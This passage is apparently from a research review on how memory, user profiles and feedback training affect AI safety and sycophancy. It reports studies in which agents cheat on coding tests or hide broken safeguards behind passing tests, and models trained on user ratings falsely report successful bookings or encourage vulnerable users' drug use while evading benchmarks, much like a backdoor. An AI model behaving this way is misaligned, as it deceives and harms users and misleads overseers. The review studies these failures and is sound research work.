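The GPT-4o-mini row is also puzzling. Its rate without memory is 2.5%, while Guo and colleagues measured 23.1%. Yet the two studies report the same rates with A-Mem, Mem0 and MemOS to one decimal place. Different classifiers are unlikely to match on those three rates and differ ninefold on the fourth. The rates with and without memory may come from different measurements, in which case the rise for GPT-4o-mini is overstated, and perhaps the rises for the newer models too.

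Another test of recent models suggests the opposite. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, used AgentHarm, a set of 176 tasks in which a model uses tools over several steps, and put a short biography with an ordinary office job and a few hobbies before each task. The harm score measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes.

With the biography, the score fell from 38.9% to 32.1% for DeepSeek 3.2, from 51.8% to 46.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 13.7% to 11.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Refusals of harmless tasks also rose, from 27.8% to 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The protection was fragile, and when Yildirim added a simple jailbreak prompt to the harmful tasks, the biography raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 22.8% to 28.0%.

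DeepSeek's V3.2 model appears in both experiments, and became less safe with retrieved memories but safer with a biography. The most likely reason is that the memories were more relevant to the requests. A memory system selects the texts closest to each request, whereas every task came with the same unrelated biography. This explanation fits the theme-matching result and the finding by Vijjini and colleagues that refusals became more common as a profile listed more identities. Nobody seems to have tested it directly, and the experiments also differ in their tasks and judges. A direct test would give the same model the same harmful requests with matching memories, unrelated memories and a generic biography.

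### When the assistant can act

Memories can also make an agent act less safely when nobody asks for anything harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested whether memories of everyday traits, such as impatience, affected the settings that agents chose in unrelated professional tasks, such as whether to log an action or wait for approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed seriously from safe settings in 23% of tests without memory and in 77% to 91% with it. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 29% to between 37% and 49%.

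Records of ordinary work can have the same effect. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes an agent that handles routine configuration jobs for weeks. As its memory fills with tasks related to passwords and other credentials, it starts to treat access to them as normal and stops masking them. The paper calls this temporal memory contamination and tests for it across seven memory designs.

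In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user's request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up led agents to skip it on high-stakes tasks too. A legitimate repair of a software test led them to hide broken safeguards behind passing tests. In both cases the agent applied a permission outside its original setting, much as models tested on PS-Bench treated a harmless part of someone's life as a justification for an unrelated request. More capable models were not always safer. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, the stronger Claude Sonnet and Opus models cheated more with memory.

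## How models learn to please each user

Stored memories can make a harmful request look legitimate. They can also make an assistant sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Information about the user in the prompt can cause sycophancy, and training on users' approval can build it into the model's weights.

### Advice with and without the user's history

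For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. On average, each student sent 90 queries, which together with the replies came to about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without a student's history in the prompt. The conflicts came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in all ten cases. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

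| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

A memory profile is a summary of the user that a model writes from their conversations. With a profile, the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies that found no fault with the user rose by 45 percentage points, to about three-quarters. The abstract reports this rise as 45%. The regression behind the figure has separate terms for men and for liberals, so the 45 points strictly describe only the eight students who were neither. Those terms were not significant, but with 38 people only large differences would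 have reached significance.

Some of the increase in sycophancy does not depend on information about the user. When Jain and colleagues replaced a student's history with unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length, sycophantic replies still rose by 5 to 15 points in three of the models. The prompt containing the memory profile also instructed the model to personalise its answer, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts in the profile.

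Their second test measured how far a model mirrors a user's political views. Students compared two explanations of a possible government policy, one written with their history and one without, and rated how closely each matched their own views on a four-point scale. Adding the history made no significant difference on average. The students also rated how accurately the model had guessed their politics, and the match was closer when the guess was good. Compared with no guess, a very accurate one was associated with a rise of about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Mirroring may therefore grow as models get better at inferring who they are talking to.

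### What memory extraction leaves out

Memory profiles may increase sycophancy more than full conversations do, partly because extraction drops the assistant's replies. For *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a simulated user expresses a plausible mistake, then asked models a multiple-choice question on the same subject. The models had no context, the full conversation, or notes extracted from it by one of three memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep). The sycophancy rate is how often a model switches to the user's wrong answer on questions it gets right without context. The table gives the rates for GPT-5.2.

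| Questions | No context | Full conversation | Zep | MemOS | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | 1.3% | 1.1% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| Moral choices | 1.0% | 5.7% | 18.1% | 34.3% | 41.2% |

The full conversation contains the same mistaken claim, so the claim alone can't explain the jump on moral questions. Bensal and colleagues attribute the jump to the extraction step, which mostly records what the user said. When the simulated assistant pushed back on the mistake instead of supporting it, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. Zep's notes seem to preserve more of the assistant's position, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user conceded the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

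Replacing Mem0's notes with a short summary of both sides of the conversation cut the rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8% and slightly raised accuracy on a separate test of factual recall. The summaries were about as short as the notes, so the improvement came from what they kept. When the user had been right and the model wrong, though, notes from Mem0 and MemOS helped, leading models to the correct moral answer about 87% of the time, compared with 72% for the full conversation.

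The effect was large only on moral questions, which had two options. On science and medicine questions, the rise was 1 to 3 points. A model may take a stored note about a user's moral principle as the standard the user wants it to apply, although Bensal and colleagues drew the questions from a dataset that excludes controversial principles.

### What the PRISK percentages measure

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with a benchmark called PRISK. Each model answered with no information about the user, with retrieved memories, with a profile of ten attributes such as age, job and health, and with both memories and profile. The abstract reports average degradations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These are drops in points on 0–100 scales from the condition with no user information to the one with both, as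 the averages below, recalculated from each model's scores, confirm.

| Score (higher means less change) | No context | Memories | Profile | Both | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out irrelevant personal details | 100 | 95 | 51 | 54 | 45.9 |
| Recall of useful options | 81 | 55 | 43 | 40 | 41.7 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 87 | 67 | 31 | 25 | 61.7 |

For the first score, a language model judged how far an answer brought in personal details on questions where the user's identity is irrelevant. A model without a profile has no details to bring in, so it is guaranteed to score 100. For the second, Wang and colleagues collected all the options, usually about 20, that a model offered to 50 users who asked the same advice question. They marked which options would be useful to each user and measured what share of those options the user's answer contained. A shorter list of well-chosen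 options would also lower this score, so the fall doesn't always mean worse advice.

The third score measures how far an answer drifts from a neutral one towards the user's stated preference, not how often a model flatters people. Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.8 on this scale, yet in a separate test it sided with 67.5% of the users the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. Adding a profile raised that rate by 19.5%.

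When Wang and colleagues changed a profile to favour the opposite side, 94.8% of the replies switched sides too, which is the best evidence that models follow the user's preference. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to consider first whether it needed the personal information raised its score for leaving out irrelevant details from 21.5 to 81.0. Its score for resisting sycophancy rose only from 0.4 to 21.0, so a model can stop mentioning a user's traits and still slant its answers towards them.

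### Counting only unwarranted agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and sent them to 14 models. Agreeing with a user is often right, so they labelled whether each user's claim was valid before scoring the reply, and counted agreement as a failure only if the claim called for correction or qualification.

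Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and coding lowered the rate by 1.5 points. When 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the message, the increase was only 2 to 4 points.

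The 7-point rise is much smaller than Jain and colleagues' 45 points or PRISK's 61.7, mainly because the three studies measured different things. It is the fairest estimate of harm among the three because it excludes cases where the model was right to agree with the user. However, the users and messages were synthetic, so it doesn't show how often real users get undeserved agreement.

### Why approval is a poor guide to a user's interest

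Personalised preference learning treats a user's choices as evidence of what is good for that user. But people rate a reply before they know how following it will turn out. They also tend to like being told they are right, and they can't always check what the assistant did.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on these ratings would therefore reinforce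 sycophancy.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in feedback from users of Anthropic's Claude. They used a classifier to search more than 500,000 rated interactions for ones that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. These got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users had acted on Claude's words or judgements, and many of those users expressed regret. The comparison can't show how the same people would have rated a different reply. Severe cases were also rare, and even the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

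Pooled preference data favours agreement less strongly than these ratings might suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether people in three public datasets preferred the more validating of two replies. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was more validating in 36% of pairs and less validating in 25%. The gap was 9 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. It was often largest where the user's claim was valid. But Arena voters also favoured validation of mistaken moral claims, by 23 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less validating reply to such claims. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that a standard preference model at Anthropic neither strongly rewarded nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

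A personalised reward model lacks the protection of pooling, where other people's choices can outweigh one user's preference for flattery or harmful answers. Preference accuracy can't reveal the problem, since a model is scored as correct when it predicts that the user will choose the flattering answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for validation was stronger in conversations where the user seemed unreceptive to disagreement, so the people who most need a second opinion may train the model not to offer one.

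Replacing users' ratings with an automated judge does not remove the incentive to please users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring criteria for values such as supportiveness, and some rewarded validating the user's views. A small model trained on criteria that emphasised 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria emphasised the opposite values. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to cause problems, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects. Still, the risk applies to personalised reward models that write their own criteria for each user.

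### Training on a thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on its users' ratings. They began with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and repeated three steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users, played by other language models.
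2. The users give some conversations a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down.
3. Training makes the first kind of reply more likely and the second kind less likely.

Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings tested. In one, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users tended to react badly if it mentioned the error. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. In another, which resembled therapy, users wanted support for a habit such as drug use and rewarded the model for giving it, so it learned to encourage them.

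Most real people would not reward that, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users vulnerable to manipulation. The other 98% gave good ratings to sound advice. The model learned to encourage the harmful habits of the 2% while still giving everyone else sound advice.

It could do this because the prompts included some background on each user, which hinted that the vulnerable ones were gullible or overdependent and the others independent. Suppose that encouragement pleases only the vulnerable 2% and sound advice pleases only the rest. A model that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98% of users, and only a model that can tell the two groups apart can please everyone. Targeting adds just 2 points of average approval, but training kept pushing the model towards it. The effect also appeared when other differences in background, rather than the word "gullible",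 marked out the vulnerable users.

### Why average tests miss it

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two standard sycophancy tests and one toxicity test. Scores often didn't change even when every simulated user in training was vulnerable, and when 2% were vulnerable, scores were no different from the original model's. The test questions rarely describe a person like the vulnerable users, so they do not trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue.

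Testing on realistic users can miss harm that affects only a few of them. If 2% of users get harmful replies, a test with 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of including none of those users. Otherwise, it would typically find one to three bad conversations, which would barely change the average score. A developer would have to test each type of user separately and know which types to look for.

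The remedies worked only in part. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. The other remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. With this filter, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect.

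The users were simulated, and real people's ratings are much less consistent. The background details also made vulnerable users unusually easy to recognise. However, the researchers saw harmful behaviour in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters, and they expect separate models for each user to make the problem worse. A shared model has to work out from the prompt who will reward encouragement, whereas a model trained on one vulnerable user's ratings gets that signal from every rating.

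### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company said user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift, but it published no measurements separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

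Adding user ratings to the main signal can make a flattering reply outscore an honest one if the ratings carry enough weight. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0 on user ratings, and a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.8. If ratings count for half as much as the main signal, the honest reply scores higher overall, 1.0 to 0.8. If they count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.2 to 1.0.

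OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. Later studies suggest why both could be true. A profile's effect varied widely between models and depended on where the profile appeared in the prompt.

OpenAI's tests failed for much the same reason as the benchmarks in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The company tried the update on a small share of users, looked at their ratings, preferences and usage, and found that they liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive ratings. Ratings had helped to shape the model, so they were a poor check on whether training had pushed it too far towards winning high ratings.

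In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer more personalisation features, saying that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users. Choosing a personality gives users control, but it may also let people who enjoy flattery ask for more of it.

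### Adapting to a person without flattering them

Much of what looks like sycophancy is good service. A beginner needs a simpler explanation than an expert, a grieving person needs a gentler tone, and someone with a nut allergy shouldn't have to mention it every time they ask for a recipe. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) points out that politeness, empathy and rapport look the same whether or not they reinforce a mistake. It argues that researchers must define the boundary between helpfulness and sycophancy before they can build a detector. Wang and colleagues accept that some changes PRISK counts as risks may be desirable, such as when a companion app matches its user's mood.

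The studies differ on where adapting to a user becomes sycophancy. Bensal and colleagues use questions with an agreed right answer, so adapting the explanation is acceptable but changing the answer counts as sycophancy. This is the clearest test, but few personal questions have an agreed right answer. Jain and colleagues rely on the verdict of a Reddit forum for personal advice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have the broadest rule, which also covers contested claims and personal experiences that nobody can verify. Under their rule, a model may acknowledge that a user feels betrayed but should not simply accept the user's account of another person's motives.

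Cheng and colleagues provide the best evidence that tone and content can be separated. They varied whether replies were warm and human-sounding or neutral, and separately whether they took the user's side. Taking the user's side changed how right participants felt and how willing they were to make amends, but tone had no significant effect on either. A developer could therefore adapt the warmth of a reply to each user without changing the substance of the advice.

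Warmth and sycophancy may be harder to separate in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A personalised reward model that learns from whole replies has the same difficulty. If a user keeps choosing replies that are both kind and uncritical, it is unclear from those choices which quality the user wanted. Asking users to choose between, for example, a kind reply that disagrees and a blunt one that agrees would help to separate the two.

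Politics is the hardest case because there is no agreed measure of how much a model can mirror a user's views before it goes too far. Jain and colleagues concede that the answer depends on one's values, but suggest that a model should recognise a user's views and still introduce alternatives when appropriate. A conservative and a liberal might then get explanations of the same tax policy that start from different concerns but contain the same facts and the main objections.

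## Which safety limits stay the same for everyone, and how they can be enforced

An assistant's memories of a user can make a harmful request look legitimate, and a user profile can make the assistant flatter the user. But an assistant that knows nothing about its user can also do harm, because some answers that are harmless to most people are dangerous to a few.

### Answers that are dangerous only to some users

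*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines user-specific safety as a model's ability to recognise and refuse to give replies that are safe for the general population but put a particular group at risk. For example, answering "How long can a person go without eating?" is safe for most people but could worsen the illness of someone with anorexia. A shopping assistant can safely order beer for most adults, but not for someone who is pregnant or has an alcohol use disorder.

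To test for this ability, In and colleagues built U-SafeBench from 157 user profiles, each describing a medical condition or a criminal record. The benchmark contains 1,507 requests, each paired with a profile that makes it risky, and a model passes if it refuses. Since a model could pass by refusing everything, they also sent models 429 requests with an ordinary profile, such as a healthy adult with no criminal record, and counted how often the models helped.

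| Model | Refused when the profile made the request risky | Helped when the profile was ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 69.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 46.2% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.4% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.4% | 91.8% |
| Average of 18 models | 18.6% | 81.6% |

On average, the profile seems to have made no difference, as models refused 18.6% of requests when it made them risky and 18.4% when it did not. This comparison is rough because the two sets of requests weren't identical, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but it also refused 30.5% of the requests that came with an ordinary profile, so nearly half of its safety score may reflect general caution. Models refused risky questions more often (43%) than risky tasks such as buying a product (10%).

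Some models refused risky requests much more often when they first listed what to avoid for the user, then answered with that list in the prompt. Across 15 models, refusals of risky requests rose from 21.3% to 28.0%, while help for ordinary users fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. Five models gained 16 to 22 points each and account for most of the rise, while four models got worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 63.8% to 83.5%.

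The benchmark counts only a refusal as safe, which is a crude standard. A good pharmacist would often answer a risky question with a warning or suggest an alternative, but a model that did the same could fail the test. The helpfulness test uses ordinary profiles, so it leaves out the people most likely to suffer from too much caution. A model that refused every request from anyone with depression would score 100% for safety, and its helpfulness score would not drop. Many people would also object to an assistant that refused to help someone light a campfire because of an old arson conviction.

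### Health advice rescored with the user in view

Real conversations give a better idea of how often the problem arises. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their complete ChatGPT histories, which included 15,555 health conversations.

Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies from 1 to 7, where lower scores mean greater risk, and each conversation received the score of its worst reply. A score of 3 or less counted as high-risk. The model then rated the replies again using a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as chronic illnesses, medication, state of mind and family circumstances. Only 5,657 conversations, from 427 users, had such a history.

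| Country | High-risk without the profile | High-risk with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| India | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 36.5% | 51.1% |

In each country, about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe became high-risk, while only 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones became safe. In India, about 18 of every 100 conversations moved into the high-risk group and about 3 moved out.

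The profile raised the high-risk share most for fitness and lifestyle advice, by 26 to 30 points. Such advice looks harmless on its own, but fasting or lifting heavy weights can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery. Conversations about emotional wellbeing had the next largest rise, at 14 to 24 points.

These figures may overstate the effect of the profile. Under the second prompt, the judge had to decide whether a reply was safe for a particular person with known problems, and that instruction may lead it to find more risk whatever the profile says. Scoring the same replies with another user's profile would show how much of the rise comes from the instruction. One of the researchers found a concrete fault in all 128 high-risk conversations in a sample, but that check covered only ratings made without the profile. The users were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing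 site, so the rates may not hold for other people.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude that ChatGPT used what it knew to personalise its tone and content but left its safety behaviour unchanged. The data don't fully support this, because the profiles contain everything a user had revealed in any earlier conversation. The histories begin in December 2022, before ChatGPT had memory, so in some cases it could not have known about the ulcer. The experiment measures how often an answer was unsuitable for its user, whether or not ChatGPT had access to the relevant information.

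Better general models did not solve the problem over this period. Without the profile, the high-risk share rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in two of them. The pattern remained after adjustment for country and type of question, although other changes over time may have contributed.

### Letting personal facts tighten limits

These results and the PS-Bench experiment both show too much leniency, although they seem to conflict. In PS-Bench, memories of the user made assistants less safe by leading them to excuse requests that were harmful from anyone. Here, a judge without personal facts approved advice that was dangerous for the person who received it.

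A rule that fits both findings is to let any personal fact tighten a limit, but to require much more before one loosens it. An assistant would use a note about blood-thinning medicine to warn against a common painkiller, an example from *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), but would not treat a love of hiking as a reason to explain something dangerous about fire. In the Indian data, this rule would have caught the 18 in every 100 conversations that became high-risk, but would have been unnecessarily cautious in the 3 that became safe.

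The rule would sometimes be unfair. Nurses have good reasons to ask about overdoses, and an assistant that ignored their profession would serve them badly. The rule would also give people a reason to hide their problems. Someone who mentions depression once and then can't get a cocktail recipe may decide to tell the assistant less, which would make it less able to protect them. Adding a warning to an answer instead of refusing mostly avoids this problem, so a developer could use personal facts mainly to add warnings and refuse only when the risk is severe.

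### What may adapt and what must not

Bounded personalisation means letting a model adapt to its user only within limits that are the same for everyone. Gârbacea divides behaviour into three groups according to who bears the consequences.

| How far to personalise | Examples |
|---|---|
| Freely | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| With safeguards | Questions of values, sensitive or emotional subjects, vulnerable users |
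| Not at all | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, misinformation, content that harms other people |

Gârbacea reasons that the length of an answer mostly affects the person who reads it, so that person should decide. False or dangerous content can affect others, so no user's preferences should change the limits on it. For preferences that fall between these two, users should be able to see what the system has learned about them and correct or delete it, and the system should take care not to reinforce harmful patterns.

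The health results show that "safety-critical information" can't mean giving everyone identical answers. Advice to fast for a day may be fine for one person and dangerous for another. The rule behind the answers can stay the same, for example "do not give people advice that is likely to injure them". Doctors owe every patient the same duty of care and still write different prescriptions. On this reading, facts about a user can change which answers the rule allows, but the user's wishes cannot.

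Dividing behaviour by who bears the consequences also leaves a gap, because much of the harm from personalisation, including flattery, falls on the user. Gârbacea lists emphasis among the things a system may adapt, but an assistant could mislead users with only true statements by choosing the ones each user likes.

To prevent that, Gârbacea proposes that systems satisfy preferences as far as possible while still exposing users to a range of views. This constraint has the same mathematical form as a cap on harmful answers, but a developer would first need a way to measure the diversity of views.

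### Who sets the limits

Gârbacea argues that no way of pooling preferences is neutral, drawing on Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result on the flaws of voting systems. The same argument applies to safety limits, because a rule that binds every user also has to settle disagreements, and some users will be bound by a limit they reject. The raters in Ali and colleagues' study disagreed about most replies, so a developer can't simply look up which limit most people would choose.

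Gârbacea answers that legal systems face the same difficulty and earn acceptance through their procedures. Limits would be legitimate if people set them through open deliberation and could contest them afterwards. This is a reasonable goal, but AI companies currently write most of the limits themselves, and users who dislike one can do little except switch to another company's assistant.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues proposed a three-tier scheme in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. Governments would set outer limits that nobody can change, the company offering an assistant could add its own, and each user would decide how the assistant behaves within both. Users couldn't remove a safety rule, and a children's app could be stricter than a general assistant. People would still disagree about what belongs in the outer tier, and governments don't agree with one another. A short list of outer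 limits would be easier to agree on but would leave more power with companies.

Another objection is that personalisation undermines shared standards, because nobody can audit millions of different assistants. Gârbacea points to common limits and replies that assistants with a single reward model already behave inconsistently between users. But that inconsistency is a fault, so it can't justify adding more.

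Keeping the same safety limits for everyone depends largely on testing. An auditor can check a limit by sending the same harmful requests on behalf of many users, though a small sample can miss rare types of user. If each user has a separately tuned model, even a large sample can only estimate how common failures are, and can't show that any particular person's model is safe.

### Where a developer can enforce a limit

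Developers can enforce safety limits by building them into the training objective, protecting them during later tuning, or checking the model's inputs and outputs as it answers.

| Method | What it protects | What it costs | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap or penalty on a safety cost | Refusals of harmful requests | Safety labels, and often a second model | Small models tuned on pooled preferences |
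| Limits for each user in the reward | Users from content they need to avoid | Some relevance | Film and game recommendations |
| Refusal wording held near a reference model | Refusals that earlier training taught | Extra computation in training, and up to 3 points of accuracy | Tuning for maths and text classification |
| Reminder about risky memories | Judgement of requests when memories are present | An extra step per reply, and sometimes worse recall | One small model with personal memories |

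None of these tests used a reward model fitted to one person's choices, so the evidence that the first and third methods would protect a personalised model is indirect.

### Capping the cost of unsafe answers

A reward model that learns from one user's choices will also learn any taste for harmful answers. A cap on safety cost leaves that reward model alone but gives the language model a second standard to meet. A cost function c(x, y) scores how harmful reply y is to prompt x, and the developer trains the language model π to solve

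maximise E[r(x, y, u)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ P₀), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ b

The first part is the usual objective, which raises user u's reward and penalises drift from the starting model P₀. The condition caps the average cost at b. Only the reward depends on the user, so this is a formal statement of bounded personalisation. To cover user-specific safety, the cost could also depend on facts such as the user's medical conditions, as long as it isn't trained on the user's choices between replies.

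Training can't easily obey a hard condition, so developers turn it into a penalty of adjustable size, λ, which gives the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y, u)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ P₀) − λ(E[c(x, y)] − b), with λ ≥ 0

Training alternates between improving the model with λ held fixed and adjusting λ, raising it if the average cost is above b and lowering it if the cost is below. For any fixed λ, the best model gives each reply a probability proportional to P₀ · e^(β(r − λc)), so the penalty λc is subtracted from the reward r.

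The average in the condition matters a lot once users have their own rewards. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to refuse a certain request or answer it harmfully, β is 1, a harmful answer has a cost of 1 and a refusal has a cost of 0. For 99 of every 100 users, the refusal's reward is 2 points higher than the harmful answer's, and for the remaining user it is 2 points lower. The cap is 5%.

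| λ | Harmful answers for the 99 | Harmful answers for the one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 12.7% |
| 1.1 | 4.3% | 71.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% |

At λ = 1.1 the system meets its cap, yet the user who wants harmful answers gets one 71% of the time. Protecting that user, or other people from that user, requires the cap to hold for each user separately. This needs a larger penalty, which also applies to harmless answers that the cost function wrongly flags. Such an answer must beat the alternatives by 5 points of reward to be the more likely reply.

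Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, uses a Lagrangian of this kind. It trains a reward model and a cost model, then runs reinforcement learning while adjusting λ. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *BSO* that each stage can be unstable. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) add in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* that mistakes in the two learned models carry over into the final behaviour. They accept that the approach works for language models, where each answer is a separate decision, but warn that the errors build up over long sequences of actions. They tested control tasks rather than language models, though an assistant that takes many steps for its user faces a similar problem.

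Nguyen and colleagues avoid the extra models by using yes-or-no safety labels and a fixed penalty:

r_safe(x, y) = r(x, y) − C · s(x, y)

where s is 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one. As C grows without limit, the best model under this reward is the same as under a rule that forbids every unsafe reply. In practice a very large C makes training unstable. In tests with a model of half a billion parameters, small values left unsafe replies too common and C = 30 gave the best balance. From 40 upwards, replies became less helpful and no safer.

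The method avoids the instability by editing the preference pairs. It swaps the two replies when the preferred one is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, and drops the pair when both are unsafe. This makes it possible to train with a moderate C. On two small models, the method gave a better balance of helpfulness and safety than four alternatives, including Safe RLHF.

A developer could apply the same edit to one user's pairs before fitting a personal reward model, which would stop the model from learning a preference for harmful answers. But the edited pairs would misrepresent what the user likes. Someone who chose a harmful answer because it was detailed would appear to prefer short refusals. Dropping the pair avoids this distortion but also removes a safety example from the training data. Nguyen and colleagues worked with pooled data, where one person's swapped pairs have little effect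 on the style of answers anyone receives.

### Limits that differ between users

The clearest test of limits set for individual users comes from film and game recommendations. *SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent choosing a film for an eight-year-old. The parent wants a heroine who fights monsters, but no guns, gore or sudden shocks. *Resident Evil* fits the request but breaks the limits, while *Coraline* satisfies both.

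They defined 20 sensitivities, such as an aversion to gore, and had a language model infer one from each of thousands of Reddit conversations. To score a film m for sensitivity t, they used published ratings of five kinds of content on a scale from 0 to 3:

risk(m, t) = w(t) · s(m) / (3 × the sum of the weights)

Here s(m) lists the film's five ratings and w(t) gives the weight of each rating for that sensitivity. If violence and frightening scenes matter equally, a film rated 2 and 3 on them has a risk of 5/6, or 0.83, and counts as unsafe because that exceeds the threshold of 0.66. A film rated 1 and 2 has a risk of 0.5 and counts as safe. A specific trigger, such as a scene with needles, sets the risk to 1 for a user who needs to avoid it, whatever the other ratings are.

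Hao and colleagues first trained models on examples that listed the unsafe films, explained why they were unsafe and recommended only the others. They then used reinforcement learning to reward recommendations that matched Reddit users' suggestions and penalise unsafe ones, with a heavier penalty near the top of the list.

| Model | Unsafe films in the top five | Suggested films found in the top ten |
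|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 21.8% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 1.2% | 11.1% |

Training made the small model both safer and better at recommending films, though it matched the test's "correct" films about a fifth less often than GPT-5.2. The comparison models had no safety mechanism, so it is unclear how much of the gain a carefully worded prompt would have achieved. Raters found violations in fewer than 0.5% of cases when they assessed recommendations from two other trained versions. But raters who checked 50 of the test cases thought the "correct" films respected the user's limit in only 74% of them, which makes the measure of matches less reliable.

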